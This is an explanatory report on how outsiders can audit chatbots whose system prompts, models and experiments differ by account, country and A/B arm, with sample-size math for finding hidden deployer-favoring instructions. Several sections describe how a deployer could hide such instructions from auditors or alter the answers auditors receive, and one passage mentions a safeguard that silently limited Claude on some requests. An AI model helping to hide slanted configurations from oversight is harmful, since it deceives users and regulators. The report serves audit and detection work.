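# Auditing chatbots whose configuration differs by user, region and experiment

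## How one chatbot comes to run many configurations

To audit a chatbot, an outsider such as a researcher, journalist or regulator asks it questions and examines the answers for errors, bias or hidden influence. This is difficult with the large consumer chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, because the companies do not give everyone the same system. Two people who type the same question at the same moment may get answers from different models, with different instructions and safety filters.

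A chatbot's configuration is everything besides the user's message that shapes an answer: the model version, filters, routing rules, tools, settings and system prompt. The system prompt is text that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation to instruct the model, and users usually do not see it. This report calls that company the deployer, whether or not it built the model. A slice is the set of users or requests that receive one particular configuration. It may be as large as a country or as small as a fraction of a percent of accounts. Most slices exist for ordinary reasons, but they matter to an auditor because a deployer could also put an instruction that serves its own interests into only one of them.

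### From message to answer

Suppose a student in Manchester with a free account asks a chatbot, late at night, which laptop to buy. Deployers' systems vary, but the question passes through roughly these stages, and the configuration can differ at each one.

The app sends the question with an account identifier, and the deployer's servers look up the account's subscription, country and sometimes age category. The age may be an estimate, which OpenAI infers, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, from signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the chatbot and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later, so the student might have an adult's configuration in October and a teenager's in November.

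Engineers also use feature flags, software switches that turn a function on for some accounts and off for others without releasing a new version of the app. Companies use them for staged rollouts, in which a change goes to a growing share of users. OpenAI notes in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that a paying user who cannot find GPT-6 in the menu may have an account that the release has not reached. Flags also control A/B tests, in which the company gives different versions (the experiment arms) to randomly chosen shares of users and compares the results.

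The servers then assemble the system prompt, often from a template with conditional passages. xAI publishes Grok's prompts as such templates, and *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, on Volcengine's Chinese developer site, reprints the one for Grok 3. In that template, a line about searching the web appears only when search is on. A passage about memory appears only for accounts that have memory. It includes one of two explanations of how to make the chatbot forget a chat, and one of those explanations uses "tap" for phones and "click" for everything else. These conditions alone yield eight different system prompts from a single file.

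The software may insert details about the user into the prompt, such as facts from earlier chats or saved preferences. If a student mentioned in September that money was tight, the chatbot's laptop advice in December may reflect that. Two accounts with identical settings but different histories therefore run slightly different configurations, and in this narrow respect almost every long-standing account has its own configuration.

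A router may then choose the model. The router that OpenAI introduced in 2025 based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. The company kept retraining the router on users' behavior, so its selection rule changed over time. For a time in 2026, OpenAI also moved Plus and Go subscribers to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours, so the configuration could change mid-conversation. OpenAI has since cut back the automatic routing. On the Plus and Pro plans, a complex request no longer triggers a switch to deeper reasoning, though OpenAI can still switch models for safety. For organizations, older models may still reroute requests for safety or for personal finance features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

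Filters examine the request, the answer or both. Anthropic runs such filters on its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. They redirect or block requests in certain risky areas, and in most of these cases the user may get an answer from the company's next most capable model instead.

The last stage is tools, such as web search, a calculator or a shop's order system. The model chooses which tool to use partly by reading a short description of each, and these descriptions are also part of the configuration. AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles*, a guide for companies that run chatbots on Amazon's cloud, uses a shop's support agent as an example. One description of the agent's discount tool is just "Apply a discount to an order." The other adds that the tool is for making up for service problems, such as late deliveries, and that it requires a reason. The shop can switch between the descriptions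 without changing the agent's code, and customers don't see either one.

### How an A/B test assigns users

The main example in the same guide compares two similar system prompts on live customers. The first makes the agent a helpful support assistant, and the second also tells it to be proactive and to offer discounts for delayed orders. The shop sends 80% of sessions to the first prompt and 20% to the second. Two customers whose headphones are equally late may therefore be told different things about a discount, and neither could find out why.

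The software that assigns users to the arms of an experiment needs a rule that looks random across users but always gives the same user the same result. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number. The same text always produces the same number, but even two nearly identical texts produce unrelated numbers. *How bucketing works*, by the experiment software company Optimizely, describes the method. The software joins the user's identifier to the experiment's identifier, hashes the pair and reduces the result to a number between 0 and 10,000. Each arm corresponds to a range of numbers. In Optimizely's example, the experiment covers 40% of users and splits them evenly. Users with numbers from 0 to 1,999 get version A, those from 2,000 to 3,999 get version B, and those from 4,000 up stay outside the test.

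The table applies those ranges to two tests at once, with invented accounts and numbers.

| Account | Number in the test "shorter answers" | Receives | Number in the test "new search" | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user-101 | 1,083 | A | 6,720 | ordinary version |
| user-102 | 3,410 | B | 512 | A |
| user-103 | 8,877 | ordinary version | 2,950 | B |
| user-104 | 1,761 | A | 3,388 | B |

The account user-101 keeps getting version A of "shorter answers", even on a new phone, because the same two identifiers always hash to 1,083. Engineers call this sticky assignment. The software recalculates the number on every request, so the company doesn't need to store a list of who is in which arm.

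The second test assigns the same accounts differently because the software includes the test's name in the hash. Spotify built its own system on this principle. Each experiment has a "salt", an extra piece of text that the software hashes along with the user's identifier, and changing the salt reshuffles all users. Because the assignments are independent, if 20% of users get version A in each of two tests, 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get it in both. Each test sorts users into three groups (A, B and neither), so ten tests at once could produce 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. The actual number is lower, since companies can make experiments mutually exclusive, and AWS permits only one running test per gateway, the entry point through which requests arrive. But there are still too many combinations for any deployer to design or look at each one.

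A staged rollout can use the same numbers, with a single range that grows. At 1%, accounts with numbers below 100 get the new version; at 10%, those below 1,000 do, and accounts that already have it keep it. An auditor whose only account has the number 7,300 would not see the new version until the rollout passed 73%, no matter how many questions they asked.

Whether a person can see more than one arm depends on what the software hashes. If it hashes account identifiers, a person needs another account to see another arm. AWS assigns arms by session instead. Every request within a session gets the same arm, but AWS assigns an arm again for each new session, so someone who keeps starting new conversations will eventually see both.

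Optimizely's software computes the hash last, after steps that involve no randomness. It first checks whether a developer has forced the user into an arm, whether the user is on a list of named accounts, and whether the user meets the experiment's audience conditions, such as "adults on the free plan in Britain." It excludes anyone who doesn't meet the conditions. Engineers use the list of named accounts to try out their own experiments. The list would work equally well for placing an auditor's account in a chosen arm at the auditor's request (forced assignment), or for keeping a known auditor's account on the ordinary version.

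### Variation by user, region, product and experiment

Subscription is the most obvious source of variation between users. In autumn 2026, people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans received GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying subscribers were moving to GPT-6. Memory and predicted age also change the configuration for each user. These differences exist mostly for cost and safety, since large models are expensive to run and a 15-year-old asking about crash diets should probably not get the adult version of the chatbot. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*, written in March 2026 when automatic switching was still common, attributes switching between models to speed and expense, and notes that two people with identical screens may be using different systems.

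A chatbot's configuration can vary by region because laws, languages and advertising markets differ. ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, to logged-in adults on the two cheapest tiers. By August 11, the ads had launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of that month, they were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

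Answers can also vary by country. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI described a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around the local curriculum. The company also promised that localization in its consumer products may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and that where the law forces it to leave something out, the answer will say so and give the reason. On the same day, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. This claim comes from a single unnamed source and concerns what a customer wanted months before any product existed. However, OpenAI's promise about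 the balance of facts covers services it provides directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a version for a government's own use.

Products can differ even when they use the same model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automatic classifier checks each action so that the agent does not have to stop and ask the user's permission. Anthropic switched this mode on by default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It left the mode optional for large organizations, programmers using the model's programming interface (API), and customers of other companies' clouds, to give administrators time to review the change. An auditor testing through the API would therefore have learned little about what a Pro subscriber was getting.

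Grok is the clearest public example of variation by experiment. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, 2025, in which the company sent preliminary builds of the new model to a growing share of traffic on its website, on X and in its mobile apps. Throughout the rollout, xAI ran blind comparisons on live users, who preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. The company announced this on November 17, three days after the rollout ended. An auditor who tested Grok during the rollout would have been wrong to assume it was a single system, but had no announcement to correct that assumption.

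Deployers have good reasons to work this way. They learn from real use what laboratory tests miss, and trying a change on a few users first limits the damage if it turns out badly, as even small changes sometimes do. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to a system prompt to make Claude less wordy. In combination with other changes, it hurt the quality of Claude's programming, and the company withdrew it four days later.

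### Deployer-favoring instructions

A deployer-favoring instruction is any part of the configuration that makes answers serve the deployer's interests over the user's without disclosure to the user.

Suppose the deployer earns a commission from an electronics chain. It adds a line to the system prompt for adults on the free plan in Britain, telling the chatbot that when users ask what to buy, it should list the chain's products first wherever they are a reasonable choice and not mention the partnership. The student in Manchester gets a sensible list of laptops, with the best-value model fourth.

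In an invented example, a state legislature is debating a tax on data centers, which the deployer opposes. Only for accounts in that state, the deployer prompts the model to open any answer about the bill with its cost to households and to describe the supporters' estimates as disputed. Each sentence in the answer could be accurate. A voter who compared answers with a cousin in the next state might notice a difference in emphasis, but would probably attribute it to chance.

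Parts of the configuration outside the system prompt can also slant answers. A search tool that ranks the partner's pages higher would have much the same effect on the laptop list as an instruction in the prompt, and a filter that removes sources critical of the tax would similarly affect answers about it. Even a complete and accurate copy of the prompt would therefore not fully show whether the chatbot was configured to favor one side.

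The definition excludes many practices that benefit a deployer. It excludes a labeled ad below an answer if the answer itself is unaffected, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and have no influence on what it writes. It also excludes an omission that the law requires and the chatbot announces. A silent switch to a cheaper model is harder to classify, because it saves the deployer money and may give the user a worse answer but does not push the user toward anything. One measure can also serve several interests. In June 2026, Anthropic faced an outcry over a safeguard that made Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models without notifying the user, and the company apologized and made the limit visible (Willison, 2026). Such a limit may reduce danger and also hinder competitors, and nobody can determine the motive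 from the answers.

### What an auditor sees from outside

An auditor with an ordinary account sees the app, the plan, the name in the model menu, the answers and any notices the deployer displays. The menu name doesn't reliably identify the model. In ChatGPT, "GPT-6" refers to one model at most settings and a different one at the highest. The auditor doesn't see the system prompt, the flags, the router's choice or the experiment arm. In AWS's design, the deployer's services pass the record of a session's arm to one another in headers.

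Administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can look up any member and see which models that person can use and which roles and settings determine that access. The tool does not list system prompts or experiment arms.

The answers are poor evidence of the configuration too. A language model usually words its reply differently each time it gets the same question, so two accounts with the same configuration may get different answers. Similar answers may also come from different configurations.

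Suppose the deployer runs the laptop instruction as an experiment on 2% of the adults on the free plan in Britain. An auditor in California asks the chatbot a thousand shopping questions from each of ten paid accounts and finds no favoritism toward any shop. The finding is correct for those ten accounts, but asking more questions from them would not reveal the instruction, because the audience conditions exclude all ten before the hash assigns any numbers. An adult's free account in Britain would meet the conditions but would still have a 98% chance of being placed outside the experimental arm, and it would stay there. A finding of no favoritism applies only to the configurations the auditor sampled, and an outside auditor usually cannot tell which ones those were.

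## How many accounts an auditor needs to find a hidden slice

Suppose the auditor in California replaces the ten paid accounts with ten free accounts in Britain, all registered to adults. Each account now has a 2% chance of being assigned to the arm with the laptop instruction. The probability that none of the ten is assigned to it is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the auditor will probably still miss the instruction.

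The same reasoning applies to any slice. If a slice contains a share p of all accounts and the auditor tests m accounts drawn independently at random, the chance of missing the slice is (1 − p)^m. The audit's coverage, the chance that it includes at least one account from the slice, is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

For 95% coverage, the auditor sets the chance of missing the slice to 5% and solves for m, which gives m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). A slice of 1% requires 299 accounts, and a slice of 0.1% requires 2,995. Both numbers are close to 3/p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same approximation in reverse is called the rule of three, by which an auditor who finds nothing in m accounts can exclude slices larger than about 3/m with 95% confidence. Very small samples require the exact formula because the approximation is inaccurate for them. *API Benchmark Scores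 Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used three accounts per company to look for differences between accounts, and by the exact formula that many can exclude only slices above about 63%.

Veterinarians have worked on this problem for decades, because a country that exports cattle has to show that its herds are free of a disease without testing every cow. They cannot prove that the infection rate is zero. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how they instead choose a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate the survey should be able to detect, and calculate the chance of finding at least one case at that rate. An auditor has to make the same choice, because "we found nothing" has a definite meaning only with a statement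 such as "we would have had a 95% chance of finding any slice above 1%."

### Sensitivity

An account in the slice is useful only if the auditor's questions reveal the instruction. Questions about holidays will not reveal an instruction about laptops, and a mild preference for one shop can disappear in the ordinary variation between answers. An audit's sensitivity, s, is the chance that its questions reveal the instruction when the account is in the slice. Each account then reveals the instruction with probability p × s, and the chance of missing it becomes (1 − ps)^m. Meletis and colleagues give the same formula for cattle, with the accuracy of the blood test in place of s.

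The table shows how many accounts an auditor needs for a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of accounts in the slice | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

Halving the sensitivity, s, roughly doubles the number of accounts needed. It is hard to know s because it depends on an instruction the auditor has never seen. The auditor can estimate it by putting a similar instruction in the system prompt of a model they control and counting how often the questions expose it. The estimate holds only for instructions like the ones the auditor thought of. For example, an audit of shopping advice can have a sensitivity near 100% for the laptop instruction but near zero for the one about the data center tax.

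### Why more questions do not replace more accounts

Under sticky assignment, every question from an account reaches the same configuration. Asking many questions from each account therefore does very little to help an auditor find a hidden slice, even though questions are easier to add than accounts.

Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the number of observations from each group, and ρ (the intracluster correlation) measures how similar members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of observations by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the example of a survey of whether households still use a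 donated cooking stove. With 75 households in each village and a ρ of 0.20, D is 15.8, so visiting all 75 households in a village gives about as much information as visiting five households in different villages.

In an audit, each account corresponds to a village and each question to a household. The outcome is whether the question met the slice. Under sticky assignment, that outcome is the same for every question from an account, so ρ is 1 and D equals b. The auditor who asked a thousand questions from each of ten accounts collected 10,000 answers, but D was 1,000, so the effective sample size was ten. Stevenson describes values of ρ above 0.4 as uncommon in studies of disease, which makes sticky assignment an extreme case.

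Asking more questions per account raises the sensitivity, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each question has a 5% chance of exposing the instruction when the account is in the slice. Twenty questions then give a sensitivity of 64%, and a hundred give more than 99%, so further questions can add almost nothing. The next table compares ways of dividing 1,000 questions among accounts to look for a 1% slice.

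| Accounts | Questions per account | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 39% |

With a single account, the chance of detection is at most 1%, because that is the chance that the account is in the slice. Using 100 accounts works nearly as well as using the 1,000 in the bottom row, so opening 1,000 accounts to ask one question each would be a waste.

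If the software assigns arms by session, as AWS's does, ρ between sessions falls to zero. One account that meets the audience conditions and starts 299 new conversations then has a 95% chance of being assigned to a 1% arm at least once. An auditor who doesn't know whether the deployer uses per-session or sticky assignment should plan for sticky assignment.

### False alarms

The formulas so far assume that the audit never flags an ordinary account. In practice, answers vary by chance, and a statistical test at the usual 5% level flags one ordinary account in twenty. In an audit of 299 accounts with a 1% slice, about three accounts are in the slice, and the test will flag about 15 of the other 296. Even if it also flags all three accounts in the slice, five out of six flags will be false.

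False positives can make the required sample size impossible to calculate. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, a study of chickens, needed about 300 birds to detect an infection rate of 1 in 100. At the lowest test sensitivity the researchers considered, the sample-size formula gave an answer only if they assumed no false positives.

Veterinarians usually justify that assumption with a second stage. They follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, and they count only confirmed cases. An auditor can do the same by asking the 18 flagged accounts a new, longer set of questions, with a stricter test that wrongly flags one account in a thousand. The expected number of false alarms falls from 15 to 0.015. Sensitivity also falls, because a real case has to pass both stages. If the first stage catches 80% of real cases and the second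 catches 90% of those, the overall sensitivity is 72%, and the auditor needs 415 accounts instead of 299.

Sticky assignment helps because the flagged account stays in its arm, so the auditor can return to it the next day with better questions, as long as the experiment is still running. But some false alarms also persist. If a chatbot has stored a user's preference for one electronics chain, it will keep recommending that chain, and so will a chatbot on an account in a harmless experiment with a new search tool. In the second stage, the auditor therefore has to do more than reproduce the difference. The auditor should compare the flagged account with others that have the same history and settings, and check whether the difference consistently benefits the deployer.

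A confirmed case shows that the slice exists but gives little information about its size. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a guide to disease monitoring in the European Union, warns that although a clean survey puts an upper limit on the infection rate, one positive result does not show that the rate is above the threshold. If one of 300 tested accounts has the instruction, the slice could contain from about 0.01% to 1.8% of all accounts.

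### Where to open the accounts

Suppose a deployer gives an instruction to 10% of its users in one country, and that country has 1% of all its users, so the slice is 0.1% of accounts worldwide. An auditor who samples at random worldwide needs 2,995 accounts, about 30 of them in that country, while one who knows the country needs only 29 accounts from it. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* gives the same sample size for African swine fever on a Timor-Leste island with 5,000 pigs, where the survey's design prevalence was also 10%.

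The reduction in accounts comes entirely from knowing where to look. An auditor without that knowledge can use stratified sampling, which divides users into groups (strata) and samples each separately. If users were spread over 100 countries of equal size, 29 accounts in each would come to 2,900, hardly fewer than the 2,995 needed for random sampling. Stratified sampling is more valuable when countries differ in size. A random global sample of 2,995 accounts includes only about three from a country with 0.1% of users, and has a 26% chance of finding an instruction that reaches a tenth of that country's users. Sampling 29 accounts in every country gives a 95% chance in each, whatever its size. But the number of strata grows quickly as an auditor adds categories. Ten countries, four subscription plans and three access routes (say, the app, the website and the API) make 120 strata, which require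 3,480 accounts at 29 each.

In risk-based sampling, the auditor concentrates accounts in the places where they most expect to find something. These might be countries where the deployer has retail partners for the laptop instruction, or places with a pending vote that affects the company for political instructions. The table compares strategies for the instruction that reaches 10% of users in one country, assuming perfect sensitivity. The risk-based auditor picks ten countries and opens 29 accounts in each.

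| Strategy | Accounts | Chance of finding the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Random, worldwide | 290 | 25% |
| Random, worldwide | 2,995 | 95% |
| Risk-based, 80% likely to have picked the right country | 290 | 76% |
| Risk-based, 10% likely to have picked the right country | 290 | 10% |
| Country known in advance | 29 | 95% |

With 290 accounts, risk-based sampling beats random sampling if the chosen countries have more than about a 26% chance of including the right one. An auditor with only a weak hunch should sample at random. An auditor with a strong hunch should still keep some accounts in other countries, because sampling only the chosen ones can never show that the assumptions about risk were wrong.

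### Combinations of experiments

An auditor with only a few accounts will probably see both arms of an evenly split experiment but miss an arm that few users are assigned to. The chance that ten accounts all fall into the same arm of a 50/50 test is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. If the deployer runs twenty such tests at once, an auditor with ten accounts has about a 96% chance of seeing every arm of every test. The auditor has only a 10% chance of seeing one particular 1% arm.

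Seeing every arm is also different from seeing every combination. An instruction might take effect only when an account has both a new search tool and a new style of answer, because the search tool brings up the partner's pages and the new style leaves out the alternatives. Twenty tests with two arms each have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Engineers who test software with many settings rarely try them all. They use a covering design, a short list of combinations in which every possible pair of settings appears at least once. For three tests, four accounts are enough:

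| Account | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | A |

If the accounts cover all four combinations of arms (AA, AB, BA and BB) for every pair of tests, an effect that depends on any two tests will appear in at least one account. Eight accounts are enough to do this for twenty tests with two arms each.

An outsider cannot use such a design on experiment arms, because a hash assigns accounts to arms and the auditor cannot request a combination such as "A, B, B". Forced assignment would remove this obstacle. Without it, the auditor can only open more accounts and rely on chance. This is practical for twenty 50/50 tests, where 34 random accounts have at least a 95% chance of covering every pair of arms. It is impractical for small arms, because two independent 1% arms coincide in an average of one account out of 10,000,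 and the auditor would need 29,956 accounts for a 95% chance of finding one.

Covering designs are more useful for settings that users choose themselves. With five languages, four plans, three kinds of device and memory on or off, there are 120 combinations, but a covering design of 20 includes every pair of settings. Opening 29 accounts for each of the 20, or 580 in total, gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching an instruction that reaches a tenth of the accounts with a particular pair of settings, such as Portuguese and the free plan. Testing all 120 combinations this way would take 3,480 accounts. The shorter list can miss an instruction that depends on three settings.

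### How often to check

An audit can also miss an experiment because of when the tests take place. If an auditor tests on one day every 90 days, a 14-day experiment that starts at a random time has a 14/90, or about 16%, chance of including a test day. Even a perfect sample of accounts would miss the other 84% of such experiments. The silent rollout of Grok 4.1 lasted this long. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude in April 2026 and withdrew it four days later, so a test day on the same schedule would have had about a 4% chance of falling within that period.

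The alternative to these snapshots is a standing panel, a fixed group of accounts that the auditor questions every day or every few days. The next table compares three ways of using 100 accounts at a time for a year, again assuming perfect sensitivity.

| Plan | Chance of finding a 14-day experiment on 1% of accounts | Chance of finding a 1% slice that lasts all year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new accounts on one day each quarter | 10% | 98% |
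| The same 100 accounts every day | 63% | 63% |
| 100 accounts every day, with 25 replaced each month | 63% | 98% |

A fixed panel is good at catching short experiments but has only one chance to catch a long-lasting slice. If none of its 100 accounts is in the slice in January, none will be in December. Each new experiment gives the panel another chance, because the hash reshuffles accounts for each test. Two successive experiments, each on 1% of accounts, would have an 87% chance of including at least one panel member. Replacing a quarter of the panel each month combines the strengths of the other two plans, but new accounts have no earlier answers to compare with, and a sudden change in an account's answers is often the easiest sign to spot.

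Researchers have made daily questioning much cheaper for models that programmers reach through an API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send their requests, every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible choices. The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The researchers asked two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, about these changes. Both declined to give details, but Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly.

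*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's written output. It searches for questions on which two possible answers are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model alters how often each one appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest of its kind, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. Both techniques detect that something changed, but they don't show that the change favors the deployer. They are also harder to use in a consumer app, where the user cannot see the probabilities or turn down the randomness of the answers. In an audit, they are probably most useful for deciding when to run the longer and more expensive set of questions.

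Testing 300 accounts daily at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms a day, or 1,350 in 90 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) limits false alarms with e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 on each account and bets each day that the account's answers have changed. If nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many days the auditor bets. For 300 accounts, raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 6,000 keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the panel at or below 5%.

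Findings also become less reliable as they age. Meletis and colleagues describe how veterinarians update their confidence after each round of testing, then reduce it to allow for new infections. Suppose an auditor starts by assuming a 50% chance that a deployer has an instruction of the kind the audit looks for. If an audit with a 95% chance of detecting such an instruction finds nothing, the probability that there is none rises from 50% to 95%. If the deployer has a 20% chance of introducing one in the following quarter, that probability falls to 76% by the next audit. The starting figures are guesses, and an auditor who publishes a result like this should publish them too.

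### When the deployer chooses who is in the slice

So far we have assumed that accounts enter the slice by chance. A deployer that wanted to hide an instruction would instead choose accounts with the auditor's likely behavior in mind. The mathematical tool for this is the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules if the odds are good. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in accounting and environmental protection.

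*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Passengers without a ticket pay a fine if they are checked, so dodging the fare costs the same on average as buying a ticket when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough to remove the advantage of dodging. In the version for arms control treaties, a country that breaks the rules gains d if undetected and loses b if detected, so it has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection exceeds d / (b + d).

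Deterrence is a much lower bar than 95% coverage. Suppose an instruction would earn a deployer $1 billion a year if every user received it, and exposure would cost $100 million in fines and lost customers. Giving it to 1% of users would earn $10 million, and a 9.1% chance of detection would make it unprofitable. Testing ten random accounts with perfect sensitivity gives a 9.6% chance. Shrinking the slice to 0.1% would not make the instruction profitable, because the gain and the chance of detection both fall by about a factor of ten. In general, an auditor deters slices of every size by testing at least g / (b × s) random accounts, where g is what the instruction would earn if it reached everyone, b is the cost of exposure and s is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 20%, that is 50 accounts in this example.

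The dollar amounts are invented, and the result depends on generous assumptions: that the gain is proportional to the number of users in the slice, that the accounts are truly random, and that the deployer believes exposure would be costly. False alarms also weaken deterrence. In Avenhaus's model, a party has less to gain from staying honest if inspectors sometimes accuse it wrongly. Still, the calculation suggests that an audit far too small to rule out a hidden slice may be large enough to make one unprofitable on average.

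When an auditor tests matters as much as how many accounts it uses. A deployer that knows audits take place on the first day of every quarter can run its experiment between them and never be caught. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out how an inspector should spread a few inspections over many periods. In the simplest case, where discovery stops the violation but carries no further penalty, the inspector should choose every possible set of periods with equal probability. Auditing on four random days a year would catch a 14-day experiment about 15% of the time. That is no better than quarterly audits do against a deployer that ignores them, but when the days are random, a deployer cannot reduce the chance of being caught to zero by planning around the audits.

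Von Stengel also finds that an inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance. The other side then obeys the rules while any inspections remain, but it can count them and is free to cheat after the last one. An auditor could avoid ever having a last inspection by deciding each morning, with a probability of 1 in 90, whether to test that day. The auditor should announce this rule but keep the dates secret. Avenhaus finds that inspections put the inspected party at a disadvantage when it cannot observe them. Ordinary accounts give an auditor this advantage only while the chatbot's operator cannot tell them from other users' accounts, and Avenhaus notes that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often spot the inspectors first.

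### What secrecy can and cannot achieve

In an official audit, the company usually knows which questions come from the regulator. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few answers a dishonest company would have to change. If a regulator uses 400 cases, half from each of two groups, to check whether a model treats the groups equally, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

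Their remedy is to make the company answer a much larger set of questions and commit to the answers. The regulator then reads a random selection of the answers, using a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which were selected. The regulator also includes verification questions to which it already knows the model's true answers, for example because it asked them through the public service. The formula for the chance of catching a manipulation has the same form as the one for accounts, but p is now the share of answers that the company altered, s is the chance that the company fails to recognize a verification question, and m is the number of verification questions.

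Hiding the selection forces the company to alter more answers, which makes the company easier to catch. For a model that predicts reoffending, the chance of detection with 50 verification questions rose from 68% to 90%. Detection remained difficult for small groups. For a hate speech model where the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases and the gap was under one percentage point, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The researchers call hiding the questions "necessary but not always sufficient", because the larger set must still represent what real users ask. For chatbots, it must also represent the configurations real users have, because secret questions sent from a regulator's special account test only that account's configuration.

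Auditors can keep their expectations private as well as their questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who know in advance roughly what an honest system's answers should look like. A company that doesn't know what the auditor expects has trouble inventing answers that look honest. For laptops, the auditor could use unpublished ratings from an independent laboratory. The researchers also note that manipulation is easier when a company sees all the questions before answering any, which is a reason to spread them over ordinary conversations.

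If the deployer cannot tell which accounts belong to auditors, it has to choose its slice without reference to them. If the auditor's accounts are also a random sample of all accounts, the original formula applies again, and the chance of missing the slice is (1 − ps)^m even when the deployer is hostile. But an auditor's accounts are rarely a random sample. A deployer could restrict the instruction to accounts that are more than two years old and have held at least 500 conversations. An auditor who opened 2,995 accounts last month would have no chance of finding that slice, though the formula would wrongly give a 95% chance for a slice of 0.1%. Long-standing accounts that belong to real people avoid this problem, which is the main statistical argument for panels of volunteers.

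Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that may replace its model after an audit, provided that the new one gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. If the model is flexible enough to give any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling, because one answer implies nothing about any other. They measure the remaining uncertainty about how unequally the model treats two groups, on a scale where 2 is total ignorance. After an auditor has tested a tenth of all possible cases in each group, the uncertainty is still 1.8. Ruling out misconduct would require testing every case, and the researchers argue that regulators should be able to do more than ask questions.

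Their theorem concerns models that give yes-or-no answers, but the software that assigns configurations is flexible in the same way. It can give any account any configuration, so an auditor can't infer one account's configuration from another's unless the deployer follows a rule that the auditor knows. Random sampling can still put an upper bound on the size of a hidden slice, but can't rule out a small one.

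In the extreme case, the slice is a list of named people. Feature flag software already lets engineers assign individual accounts to an arm, and a deployer could use this to give an instruction about the data center tax to 200 legislators, judges and journalists. The argument about deterrence would then fail, because the gain would no longer be proportional to the number of users. One persuaded committee chair might be worth more to the company than a million shoppers. On a service with a billion users, the formula calls for about 15 million accounts to find a slice of 200, and that is enough only if auditors' accounts could be on the list. If the list contains only the 200 people's accounts, an auditor who opens new accounts will never find the instruction, however many they open. The only outsiders who could encounter it are the 200, and they would have no reason to compare their answers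 with anyone else's.

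## Controlled comparisons between accounts, countries and access routes

An auditor with an account in a hidden slice still has to notice that its answers differ from those other accounts get. A single odd answer shows little because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, so auditors use matched comparisons. They ask the chatbot the same question at the same moment from two accounts that differ in only one attribute, such as country or subscription plan. They also ask it from a third account, identical to the first, to measure how much answers vary between identical accounts. Researchers developed this design in the 2010s to measure how search engines personalized results.

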